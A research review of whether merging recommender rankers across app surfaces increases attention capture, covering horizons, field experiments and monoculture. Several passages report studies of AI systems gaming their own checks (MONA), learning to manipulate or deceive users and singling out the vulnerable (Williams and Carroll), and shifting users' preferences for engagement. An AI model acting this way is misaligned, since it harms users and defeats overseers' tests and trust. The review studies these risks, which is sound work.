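Suppose the home feed shows someone a photo of a tent. They scroll past it, but they search for campsites that evening and open a notification about hiking boots two weeks later. The system that chose the photo can be general in three ways:

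- **Breadth:** the same model also ranks the search results and picks the notification.
- **Credit across surfaces:** the evening search counts in the photo's favour.
- **Horizon:** the notification still counts after two weeks.

A system can have any of these without the others. For example, *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the horizon of a single music recommender by training it on the total reward from a listening session, with later rewards counting less. In offline estimates, this did better than training it to predict the next track or the next liked track. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) uses a much longer horizon for podcasts. It credits a recommendation for a listening habit that takes 60 days to observe, and uses a second model to forecast the habit from early signs.

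The table places several systems on the three scales, according to what counts in their training.

| System | Surfaces that one model serves | Outcomes that count | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's Explore ranker | One | Reactions to the post | Immediate |
| Xiaohongshu's OneModel | Three | Reactions to the item | Immediate |
| LinkedIn's 360Brew | Many, in tests | Reactions to the item | Immediate |
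| Pinterest's Home Feed ranker | One | Saves and similar actions on every surface | Up to a day |
| LinkedIn's notification system from 2022 | One | Visits to any part of the app | Open-ended, with later visits counting less |
| The podcast recommender | One | Listening to the same podcast | 60 days |
| Netflix's GenRec | Several | Plays, weighted by how well they predict that members will return | Long, but only through predictions |

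So far, breadth and horizon have mostly increased in different systems. GenRec comes closest to combining all three properties, but its gain in live testing was tiny. The ranker it was compared with may have learned from similar rewards, so the tiny gain doesn't show that generality is weak.

### What merging could add

A merged model gives each surface a fuller picture of the user, which Salle and colleagues call a "promptable account of the user's journey". But a separate ranker could use the same account, and Xiaohongshu's feed predictions hardly depended on ad history. The fuller picture may therefore add little on the surface where people spend most of their time.

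*Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) points out that existing recommendation foundation models, including Pinterest's PinFM and Meituan's MTFM, assume that people are logged in to an account with a continuous history. A merged model can track someone from the feed to search within an app, but not necessarily to other websites.

Merging models may also let a company rank items on a new surface without training a new model, as LinkedIn's offline tests of 360Brew suggest. The merged model would cover more surfaces but would not optimize over a longer period. It could increase total attention indirectly, because companies may open more surfaces if doing so is easier, but this is an inference that nobody has measured.

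A shared model may also become more general because it learns from behaviour it helped to shape. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform that shows how strong this effect can be even without a merger. In a campaign to reduce late-night use, the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some sleep. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost.

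Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to gather much evidence that they would like more, so its recommendations stayed the same. They call this an "inaction zone". The campaign produced that evidence, and the recommender then showed these users more related videos.

A shared model might leave such zones more often. Someone who never sees celebrity videos in the feed may still search for one, and training on that search could change what the feed shows. This too is an inference, since the experiment didn't compare shared and separate models. But it suggests that a recommender can win more attention by discovering tastes faster, without planning ahead or changing anyone's tastes. The user may have a better evening or sleep less as a result, so whether this is good for them depends on the case.

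Finally, it might be easier to train one model than many to maximize total time across surfaces. *Progressive Alignment of Recommender Foundation Model through Multi-Phase Post-Training* (2026) describes a webtoon platform that adds small surface-specific modules to a shared pretrained model. The platform then trains the system further with a reward model that predicts how deeply a user will get into a title. The reward concerns one user and one title, so it doesn't credit a recommendation on one surface for what the user does on another. In principle, though, a company could use the same step to train a shared model to increase total time.

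Pinterest's experience suggests that merging rankers saves less work than one might expect. Its separate rankers already share a reward for later actions across the app, and some tuning has to be done separately for each surface. When Wang and colleagues extended the penalty for quickly closed Pins from the Home Feed to Related Pins, they had to raise the time limit to two seconds because people look at each Pin for longer there. A merged ranker would need similar adjustments.

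### One launch for many surfaces

Companies already chose separate rankers partly for their effect on total use, but merging them lets a company select changes to several surfaces as a set. Suppose a new feed ranker reduces total time spent by 0.1% when tested alone, and a new search ranker does the same. Together they would raise it by 0.3%, because the new feed sends people to searches that only the new search ranker handles well. Two teams running separate tests would reject both. If one model made both changes, its test would show the 0.3% gain and the company would launch it.

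This may be the best argument that merging adds generality beyond breadth, but it is an inference. On the other side, a company with many small rankers can try many changes. If a new version of a large shared model takes months to develop, the company has fewer versions to choose from and selects less often, although each choice covers more surfaces.

Separate prediction heads and value formulas also limit generality while teams choose their own weights, because the feed team can keep ranking for likes and the search team for clicks. If automatic tuning sets all the weights to maximize visits to the app, the separate heads all serve that goal.

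### Does a predictor gain by changing people?

Most rankers learn to predict recorded actions. In simplified form, training looks for the weights θ that minimize:

L(θ) = Σᵢ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the data the system had about a user and an item, yᵢ is what the user did, and f_θ is the model's prediction. The records are fixed, so changing θ can't change what people did. Training therefore doesn't reward a model for making users more predictable, for example by turning them into tent enthusiasts. This is also true of a merged model, even one trained on a hundred surfaces.

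But a company uses the predictions to choose what people see, and this matters more when the labels cover a longer period. Suppose yᵢ is the number of Pins a user saves during the rest of the day. Some camping photos might get people interested in camping, after which they save many tents. The training data would contain more saves after these photos, so the model would predict more saves and the ranker would show the photos more often. The system would then favour photos that change people's interests, even though training didn't reward the model for changing them. Separate rankers would have the same effect, because it comes from crediting photos with later saves and from how far ahead those saves are counted.

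The model can also be wrong about the cause. Perhaps the photos preceded more saves only because Pinterest had shown them to people who already loved camping. Wang and colleagues face this problem in their data. After opening and saving a Pin on the Home Feed, a user averages 7.8 more feed views before the session ends, compared with 4.45 for a user who is only on the Home Feed. Users also return about 2.7 hours sooner after sessions longer than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. But keen users probably save more, stay longer and return sooner anyway, and Wang and colleagues describe the evidence as observational.

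Pinterest has also directly rewarded changes in users' interests by doubling the training weight of Pins that a user engaged with even though they were unlike any of the user's known interests. In a live test on the Home Feed, the share of weekly users who used Pinterest for two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%, and total time rose by 0.15%. Although helping someone discover gardening is not sinister, the test shows that a company can deliberately widen people's interests to keep them coming back, and that it needs only one surface's ranker to do so.

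### Incentives that selection can reveal

A predictor with a short horizon may still favour changes in its users if something outside its training selects among many predictors. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A news recommender could cause it by changing its readers' interests or driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the shift would improve the algorithm's results but training doesn't lead the algorithm to pursue it.

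One of their tests is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defect | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but it lowers the reward in the next round by a full point. A learner that maximizes only the current reward should therefore defect, and the ordinary learners did.

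Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations with frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated, although their rewards and short horizon were unchanged. This happened because a learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −0.5, so the selection step copies the cooperators.

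A common method called Q-learning also revealed the incentive, without selection. It too was set to maximize only the current reward, but it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs from a specially chosen starting point. It usually repeated its last move, so it tended to be cooperating when rewards were high, and it learned to associate cooperation with high rewards.

The researchers also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to a type of user always increased that type's interest in the topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Twenty small networks learned to predict clicks, with or without regular copying of the most accurate ones. Copying improved accuracy sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further and the mix of users change faster. Among learners of equal accuracy, copying was associated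 with larger changes above about 60% accuracy and smaller changes below it.

A company's launch process loosely resembles the copying step, and a month-long test also measures how each ranker has changed its users by then. But population-based training can select among hundreds of learners every few steps, while a company compares a few versions over weeks. The toy users also changed because the researchers had built them to. Even so, a short horizon in training doesn't guarantee a short horizon in the whole process that produces a ranker.

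### Context swapping and separate rankers

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, in which several learners take turns in several copies of the same environment. A learner that gives up reward in one copy has moved on before the benefit arrives. In the game above, a cooperating learner leaves an extra point for whichever learner comes next. Cooperators therefore no longer appear to perform better than their rivals, so the copying step stops favouring them. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without copying, though it remained as high as 20% with only ten learners and very frequent replacement.

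Separate rankers may have a similar effect by accident. Suppose one version of the feed ranker gets people interested in cooking, and they then spend longer in the video section. If each team judges its ranker only by results on its own surface, the video team gets the credit and the feed team has no reason to keep that version. If one model ranked both surfaces, the extra video viewing would count in its favor. Merging the rankers therefore removes a barrier to selecting models that change users' interests in ways that increase engagement later.

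That conclusion is inferred from a toy experiment and has two limits. First, separate rankers don't take turns, and the feed ranker serves the same users in the feed every day, so it can still improve its results there by changing those users. Second, the barrier disappears when a company judges every launch by total time in the app, with or without shared weights.

Context swapping also failed in the toy news recommender. The copies started with identical users, but they diverged, so the best recommendations in one copy were no longer the best in another. Swapping mainly hindered ordinary learners and did little to reduce the changes that copying caused. A real platform would probably face the same difficulty if it rotated rankers among groups of users.

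### Simulated users whose tastes can change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated recommenders that plan ahead, representing each user's taste as a direction on a circle. All the simulated users started with tastes near 130°. Users with tastes around 80°, and especially 270°, chose less randomly, so a recommender could win more engagement by shifting users' tastes toward those directions.

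The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time. They also judged the chosen items by the tastes users had at the start and by the tastes those users would have developed with random recommendations. The second is a rough stand-in for how people change without a recommender's influence.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
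|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users gained nothing by the standards of their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, though less strongly. The third recommender's objective also included the two other measures, so its score fell when it moved users far from either set of tastes. Its engagement was 30% below that of the unrestricted planner and 8% below that of the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which changing tastes would raise engagement, so the results don't show how often it would do so on a real platform.

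*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) illustrates the strategy with a simulation. A recommender offers a simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users differ in how likely they are to click on articles from each type of source. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. In the simulation, seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

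With left-wing users, the recommender learned to use roughly the first quarter of the session to infer what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist what they already liked, because that user's tastes couldn't be changed.

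A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can increase total clicks. Showing the strong-left user eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 expected clicks. If this raises the click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%, the last 15 articles bring in 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 extra clicks. In the actual simulation, however, a much cruder system got about as many clicks by recommending at random for the first ten articles and then sticking with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept leading to the manipulative strategy even though a less manipulative one was nearly as good. It is also somewhat reassuring, since a company that ruled out the manipulative strategy might lose very little.

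Both simulations are about horizon, and each has a single recommender on what amounts to a single surface, so neither compares one shared model with several separate ones. Unless merging also lengthens the horizon or lets the system collect rewards it couldn't collect before, the simulations don't support the claim that merging is dangerous.

### Newer tests and replies

One objection to these simulations is that real users aren't passive. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, modelled people who consume less when they notice that recommendations are influencing them. They show mathematically that such users can prevent or limit unwanted changes in their opinions while still benefiting from the platform. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to platforms where friends influence each other.

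Merging could weaken or strengthen this defence. Someone who ignores political posts in the feed may still get them as notifications if the shared model keeps predicting interest. But if the model learns from this behaviour, ignoring posts in the feed could reduce political recommendations on every surface. The models of reactive users don't cover this case.

Another reply is to keep the recommender short-sighted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea on language models and in a small grid world. In one test, a model wrote checks for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write checks that nearly any program would pass. The MONA method rewards each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's estimate of its later usefulness. Under this method, the model stopped preparing easy checks for itself, but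 the problem could return when the overseer's approval depended on actual outcomes.

This distinction raises a problem for recommenders because Pinterest's reward for later saves and Netflix's weights for actions that predict retention both come from what users did afterwards. By analogy, training a ranker on such rewards could bring back the long-term incentives that a short horizon was meant to remove, even if the ranker optimizes only one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test recommenders, and they don't recommend MONA for present-day systems, because it can also prevent a model from learning good strategies that people don't understand.

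*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) finds that the choice of horizon can help only partly. It compares eight definitions of what an AI system should do when it can change people's preferences. Each either allows influence people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the system becomes much less useful. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences, relative to how they would have developed under a baseline system. These limits resemble Carroll and colleagues' penalty. If a platform applied such limits to each surface separately, several small permitted shifts could still add up to a large one.

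More information about each user might make harmful influence more selective. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models to win positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else.

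These were chatbots rather than rankers, but an average from an A/B test could hide the same pattern. If 2% of users spend 10% more time in an app and everyone else's behaviour stays the same, total time rises by about 0.2%, a typical gain for a successful launch. A company would have to look at how the gain is distributed across users to distinguish this from a small improvement for everyone.

Most of this evidence still comes from simulations. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that simulations can explore long-term effects and what would happen under a different system, but depend on assumptions that may not hold for real people. Field studies observe real people, but usually for a short time and under limits that platforms set. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes an earlier model of one user, in which even a simple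 recommender made the user's opinions more extreme, which in turn increased engagement. That result also depends on the model's assumptions about how opinions change.

There is some field evidence that a recommender can change people. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which X's feed algorithm moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction, an effect that lasted after the algorithm was switched off. This doesn't show that the algorithm changed opinions because doing so increased later engagement. To show that, researchers would have to find that the ranker's training or selection favoured the change, for example by comparing it with an otherwise identical ranker whose selection ignored later engagement.

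### One agent or many services?

The question about recommenders reflects an older disagreement about whether many capable AI systems add up to a single agent with its own goals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that they need not. He objected to picturing advanced AI as one mind with its own goals and proposed thinking of it as a growing set of services. LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts much of this debate, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time. In a passage quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler treats agents as only one class of product that such a set can include.

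A ranker fits this definition well. It receives a user's history and some candidates, returns scores within a fraction of a second, and the task ends there. It still fits the definition if the search page uses the same weights a minute later. Even systems that plan ahead within a limited episode count as services under it.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, objects that the report neglected foundation models. The report roughly pictured a new model trained from scratch for every task, while developers now reuse one large model for many tasks. Developers of recommender systems have made the same change. But the objection concerns how developers build services, and shared weights alone don't give those services a shared goal.

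The services are also less separate than they look because they share the user's history. A series of bounded decisions can therefore have an effect that none of them would have alone. This was already true of separate rankers that used data from other surfaces, but merging them strengthens the connection between services by making more of that history available to every surface.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) explains how things could go wrong even if no single agent is in charge. In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. Many systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and the world slowly drifts away from what people actually want. In the second part, patterns of behaviour spread because they are good at gaining influence, until they dominate a system and it suddenly breaks down.

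Christiano had more powerful systems in mind than today's rankers. *Sam Clarke's Shortform* summarizes the story as one about increasingly intelligent and general agents that run companies and enforce laws. Another post makes the same point in its title, *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*. Still, the first mechanism applies to a platform with a hundred separate rankers. If every team launches whatever raises minutes of use, and minutes are a poor measure of what people value, the whole app can drift towards holding attention even if no model represents that goal.

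On this account, separate models offer less protection than Drexler's picture might suggest, because a common metric can coordinate them. Merging could still make the drift faster or more uniform. When separate teams use different stand-ins, such as saves in one place and completed searches in another, their mistakes may partly cancel out. A shared model trained on one reward would repeat the same mistake on every surface, but giving it a different objective for each surface would avoid this, so the choice of objectives again matters more than the number of models.

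## What do experiments on users show about attention across surfaces?

When people give up an app, they spend some of the freed time on other apps and some off their phones, so the total attention that apps receive is not fixed. Field experiments also suggest that a feed can hold people's attention without showing them more of what they say they want. But these experiments blocked whole apps or changed existing feeds, and none compared one shared ranker with several separate ones.

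### Where the time goes when people lose an app

In *Market Definition in the Attention Economy*, Aridor (2022) used parental-control software to block either Instagram or YouTube on 374 participants' Android phones for one or two weeks. The participants came mostly from university lab pools. Without Instagram, they spent about 23% more time on other social apps and perhaps 10% more on messaging apps. Without YouTube, they spent about 15% more time on social apps but no more on other entertainment apps, so people don't simply switch to the most similar app.

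When YouTube was blocked, participants spent much of the freed time off their phones. Their total phone use fell by 51 minutes a day, roughly what YouTube users had been spending on the app. The estimate is imprecise, but participants moved little of their viewing to computers. The published version, *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy* (Aridor, 2025), also reports that participants shifted substantial time to non-digital activities.

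Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, paid people to cut back instead. Their experiment, which ran in 2023, had 3,500 participants for Facebook and 2,768 for Instagram. Half of each group earned $4 for every hour they cut. Compared with the other half, they spent 56 minutes a day less on Facebook or 35 minutes less on Instagram. An app on their phones recorded where the time went:

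| Destination | Time cut from Facebook | Time cut from Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram or Facebook, whichever they were not cutting | 5% | 13% |
| Snapchat | 1% | 2% |
| Other phone apps | 55% | 55% |
| Off the phone, including other devices | 39% | 29% |

Meta did not fund the paper, but the researchers worked for the company in an antitrust case that depended on whether Facebook competes with apps such as YouTube. Meta therefore had an interest in evidence that users substitute broadly among apps.

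If Facebook gains minutes from the same places it loses them to, an extra minute on Facebook takes only about three seconds from Instagram. Facebook's own minutes are then a good measure of the total across both apps, so switching to a total objective would change little. The feed and the video section of a single app probably compete more directly, because they are one tap apart. The more time they take from each other, the more a per-surface objective overstates what the company gains.

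Using one product can also increase use of another. People who cut their Instagram use spent about 0.8 fewer minutes a day on Messenger, but this was one of many comparisons, so the result could be due to chance.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that less time moved offline. Before the 2020 US election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid about a quarter of them to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest to do so for one week. About a quarter of the participants provided usable data on their phone use. Among these, deactivating Facebook cut Facebook use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes, so about three quarters of the freed time went to other apps. Instagram use rose by 4 minutes a day. Deactivating Instagram cut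 Instagram use by 20 minutes a day, with no clear effect on total app use.

The two studies disagree most about Instagram, where Goodman and colleagues found that 29% of the time people no longer spent on the app went to activities off the phone. The pandemic may explain part of the difference, since people had fewer things to do away from home in autumn 2020. Both studies suggest that most of the time goes to other apps, but the share that goes offline seems to depend on the circumstances.

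Blocking an app for a few people also leaves their friends and favourite creators where they were. When India banned TikTok in 2020, all its users there lost access at once. *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia's antitrust ruling in Meta's favour, reports that nine months after the ban, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram. In a weighted average of similar countries without a ban, Facebook use hadn't changed and Instagram use had risen by about 25%. An expert witness for Meta made this comparison, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily.

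### Short videos and the feed

The same ruling contains some of the best evidence on surfaces within one app. Instagram gave Reels to most users and withheld it from a control group. Users with Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram, opened the app over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. The extra time can't have come from the feed and Stories, since total time on Instagram rose. Some of it may have come from TikTok, but the published results don't include other apps.

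This test changed the content and format on offer but did not vary how many surfaces shared a ranker. It shows that adding a surface can greatly increase total attention, whether or not its ranker shares weights with the other surfaces' rankers.

Changing the mix of posts on an existing surface can have far less effect. Facebook raised the amount of content from friends by 20% in some users' feeds and lowered it by 20% in others'. Total time on Facebook hardly changed for either group.

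A very small change can also affect how much people use an app if it reaches them at the right moment. In the late-night celebrity campaign that Luo and colleagues studied, the platform altered at most one in about 400 of the videos it served to a user each day, but both late-night and total use rose. The extra use replaced time spent outside the app, probably including some sleep.

Data on uploads is less informative. *Shorts vs. Regular Videos on YouTube* (2024) found that creators mainly used short videos for entertainment, while longer videos covered a wider range of subjects, including politics and education. Both formats can coexist on YouTube even if individual viewers replace one with the other.

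### Do people want what holds their attention?

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with a list of the newest tweets from accounts the user followed. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets from each for 806 users. The users rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

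The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings of the chronological tweets typically vary.

| Measure | Algorithm compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |

Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose, even though Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm increased time on the platform. Milli and colleagues also sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have favoured tweets that agreed with users' existing views. The audit covered only the top of each feed and didn't change what anyone saw in normal use. People may also have answered the survey according to what they think they ought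 to want.

The judge in the Meta case trusted behaviour more than surveys. Facebook users said in surveys that they wanted more posts from friends, but the time they spent barely changed when they got them, while Reels raised it enormously. The judge concluded that Meta was giving its customers what they wanted. That argument assumes that time measures what people want, which Milli and colleagues' results call into question. A person can watch videos for an hour and then wish they had stopped after ten minutes.

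In the study by Allcott and colleagues, people who deactivated Facebook for the full six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. That would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested. These effects are small, and fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment. Still, they are the opposite of what we would expect if more time in an app always made people better off.

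### What happens when researchers rerank live feeds

Researchers can now change people's real feeds without a platform's help by using a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved them up for some people and down for others. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. The rates at which they reposted and liked posts did not change significantly, so a company that checked only those rates would have missed the effect.

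*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test, in which 9,386 people were assigned either the usual feeds or one of five alternative rankers for up to six months. One ranker, for example, favoured posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from reliable sources. Each person's ranker worked on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time, which makes the test unusually relevant to shared ranking.

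On average, the five rankers changed active use by these amounts:

| Platform | Change in minutes per day |
|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 |
| Reddit | −0.20 |
| X | +0.32 |

The same rules therefore had different effects on different platforms. One reason may be that the posts available for reranking differed. A company that uses one ranker for its feed and video section could also see different effects on each, which an average across the two would hide.

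The new rankers reduced an index of hostility between political camps by about 0.03 standard deviations. They also narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. But people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being didn't change. A ranker can evidently improve one of hostility, time spent on the platforms and user experience while harming another.

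The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. About 17,000 people installed it, but only 3,739 answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups. In a blog post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team calls the change in polarization small and reports no effects in short surveys inside the feeds.

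In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and caused the conservative shift in opinions already mentioned. The experiment compared ranking with almost no ranking, so it can't show what merging two rankers would do.

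### What the companies' live tests leave open

The companies' A/B tests compare new rankers with old ones on far more people than any academic study includes. But the new ranker usually differs in design or size as well as in being shared across surfaces, as Xiaohongshu's OneModel does, so the tests can't isolate the effect of sharing.

The experiments also measure too narrow a set of outcomes. Meta's figures for its central ads model leave out time spent. Tests of merged rankers for organic content often report time, saves or visits, but companies are already trying to raise these numbers. Without asking users, a company can't tell whether they enjoyed the extra time or spent it out of bad habit.

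Most tests are also short. Shared rankers might change people's interests or how they move between surfaces, and either change could take months. An early result can even be in the wrong direction, as it was in Facebook's year-long notification test.

Companies rarely vary the objective separately from whether surfaces share a model. If the old separate rankers and the new merged one both serve the same company-wide goal, the test can't show how merging would work with per-surface goals.

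### An experiment that could separate sharing from the objective

A platform could answer the main question with four randomly assigned groups. Two groups would get separate rankers and two a shared one. Within each pair, one group's rankers would pursue a per-surface objective and the other's would pursue total time in the app. The results might look like this, with invented numbers for average minutes per day:

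| | Per-surface objective | Total objective |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rankers | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Shared ranker | 60.3 | 62.3 |

Here sharing adds 0.3 minutes with per-surface objectives and 1.3 minutes with a total objective. The 1.0-minute difference would be evidence that a shared model is better at increasing attention across the whole app, beyond any gain from slightly better predictions. If sharing added 0.3 minutes with both objectives, merging would improve the rankings without making a total objective any more effective.

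The comparison would be fair only under certain conditions:

- All four systems need the same design, the same total computing power and the same full history of each user.
- Each system should learn only from users in its own group. If they pooled their training data, the separate rankers would learn from behaviour that the shared one had produced.
- Engineers must choose new versions and value formulas by each group's own objective. If they launched whatever raised total time, the per-surface groups would gradually acquire a total objective too.

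On a social app, friends in different experimental groups would also influence each other, so the company might have to assign whole communities to the same group.

The number of users needed depends on how small an effect the company wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two effects of sharing, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly:

n = 31 × (σ / d)²

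Here d is the difference to be detected, such as the 1.0 minute above, and σ is the standard deviation of daily time among users. If σ is 60 minutes, detecting a difference of 1.0 minute takes about 110,000 people per group, and detecting 0.06 minutes, or 0.1% of the average, takes about 31 million. Using each person's earlier behaviour to predict their time would reduce these numbers. Assigning whole communities rather than individuals to each group would increase them.

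Only a large platform could run this experiment at full scale, but Meta has run a comparison of similar size since 2013. It shows no ads to a random group of Facebook users, which had 2.2 million members in January 2023. Goodman and colleagues report that people in this group spend about 9% more time on Facebook than those who see ads.

The experiment should run for at least six months, and preferably a year. Besides total time, the platform should record time on each surface, late-night use, and where people go after leaving the feed. Tracking volunteers' phones could show whether extra minutes came from other apps or from time offline. Regular surveys could ask whether people wanted to see more of what they had just seen, as Milli and colleagues did, and whether they were glad to have spent the time. The answers would matter most if the group with the shared ranker and total objective spent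 the most time in the app but was the least satisfied with it.

Outside researchers could start with a smaller experiment on a test platform. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a video platform that lets them separately control the home feed and the watch page, where a video plays. In its case study, the researchers kept the feed, the interface and a pool of 1,000 short videos the same, and changed only whether the watch page suggested videos from the current video's category or equally from five categories. They measured how many videos people watched per session and how often people returned to the feed after just one video. Researchers could adapt the platform to compare a single model for both pages with two separate ones, though they would need many more participants and videos to learn much about a service used by billions.

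## Is a shared model easier or harder to correct and regulate?

A shared model lets a company fix a problem on every surface at once, but one mistake can also reach every surface. European and American rules limit which data a platform may combine, what it may base a feed on and when it may send notifications, but few address model weights or goals shared across surfaces.

### When every surface makes the same mistake

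*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants, so people tend to worry about rare shocks. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that monoculture can also do harm in normal conditions, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

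In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's more accurate ranking, which is the same for every customer. In an invented example, a hire is worth 7.50 on average if both firms make their own lists and 7.47 if both use the vendor's. A firm that switches back alone gets only 7.45, so neither does. The loss arises because the second firm has to take the vendor's second choice, with no separate list to correct mistakes in the ranking.

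Unlike these firms, the feed and search can both show the same post, but separate rankers can still make up for each other's mistakes. If the feed's ranker wrongly puts a campsite video in 400th place, a separate notification ranker might still pick it, while a shared ranker would be more likely to miss it on both surfaces. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is more reassuring about hiring. It puts an upper limit on the loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk.

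Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, look at the people on the receiving end. They define outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same individuals or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. For three surfaces, their measure is:

H = P(all three fail the same user) / (f₁ × f₂ × f₃)

Here f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the three surfaces' failure rates. A failure might mean that the surface shows someone nothing they want. If each surface fails 5% of users independently, all three fail 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125% of users, and H is 1. If they make identical errors, all three fail the same 5%, and H is 400. On an app with 100 million users, identical errors would mean all three surfaces fail 5 million people instead of 12,500.

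The total number of failures is the same in both cases. With independent errors, about 14% of users have a problem on at least one surface, but nearly all of them can find something better elsewhere in the app. With identical errors, 95% of users have no problem, and the other 5% have a problem on every surface. A team that looks only at its own surface would see a 5% failure rate in either case.

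### Do shared backbones produce shared errors?

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether models with common parts fail the same people more often. In one set of experiments, they trained simple models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job or health insurance. They trained the models either on the same people's records or on different people's records from the same dataset. Models trained on the same records generally, but not always, failed the same people more often. Average error rates were nearly identical, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

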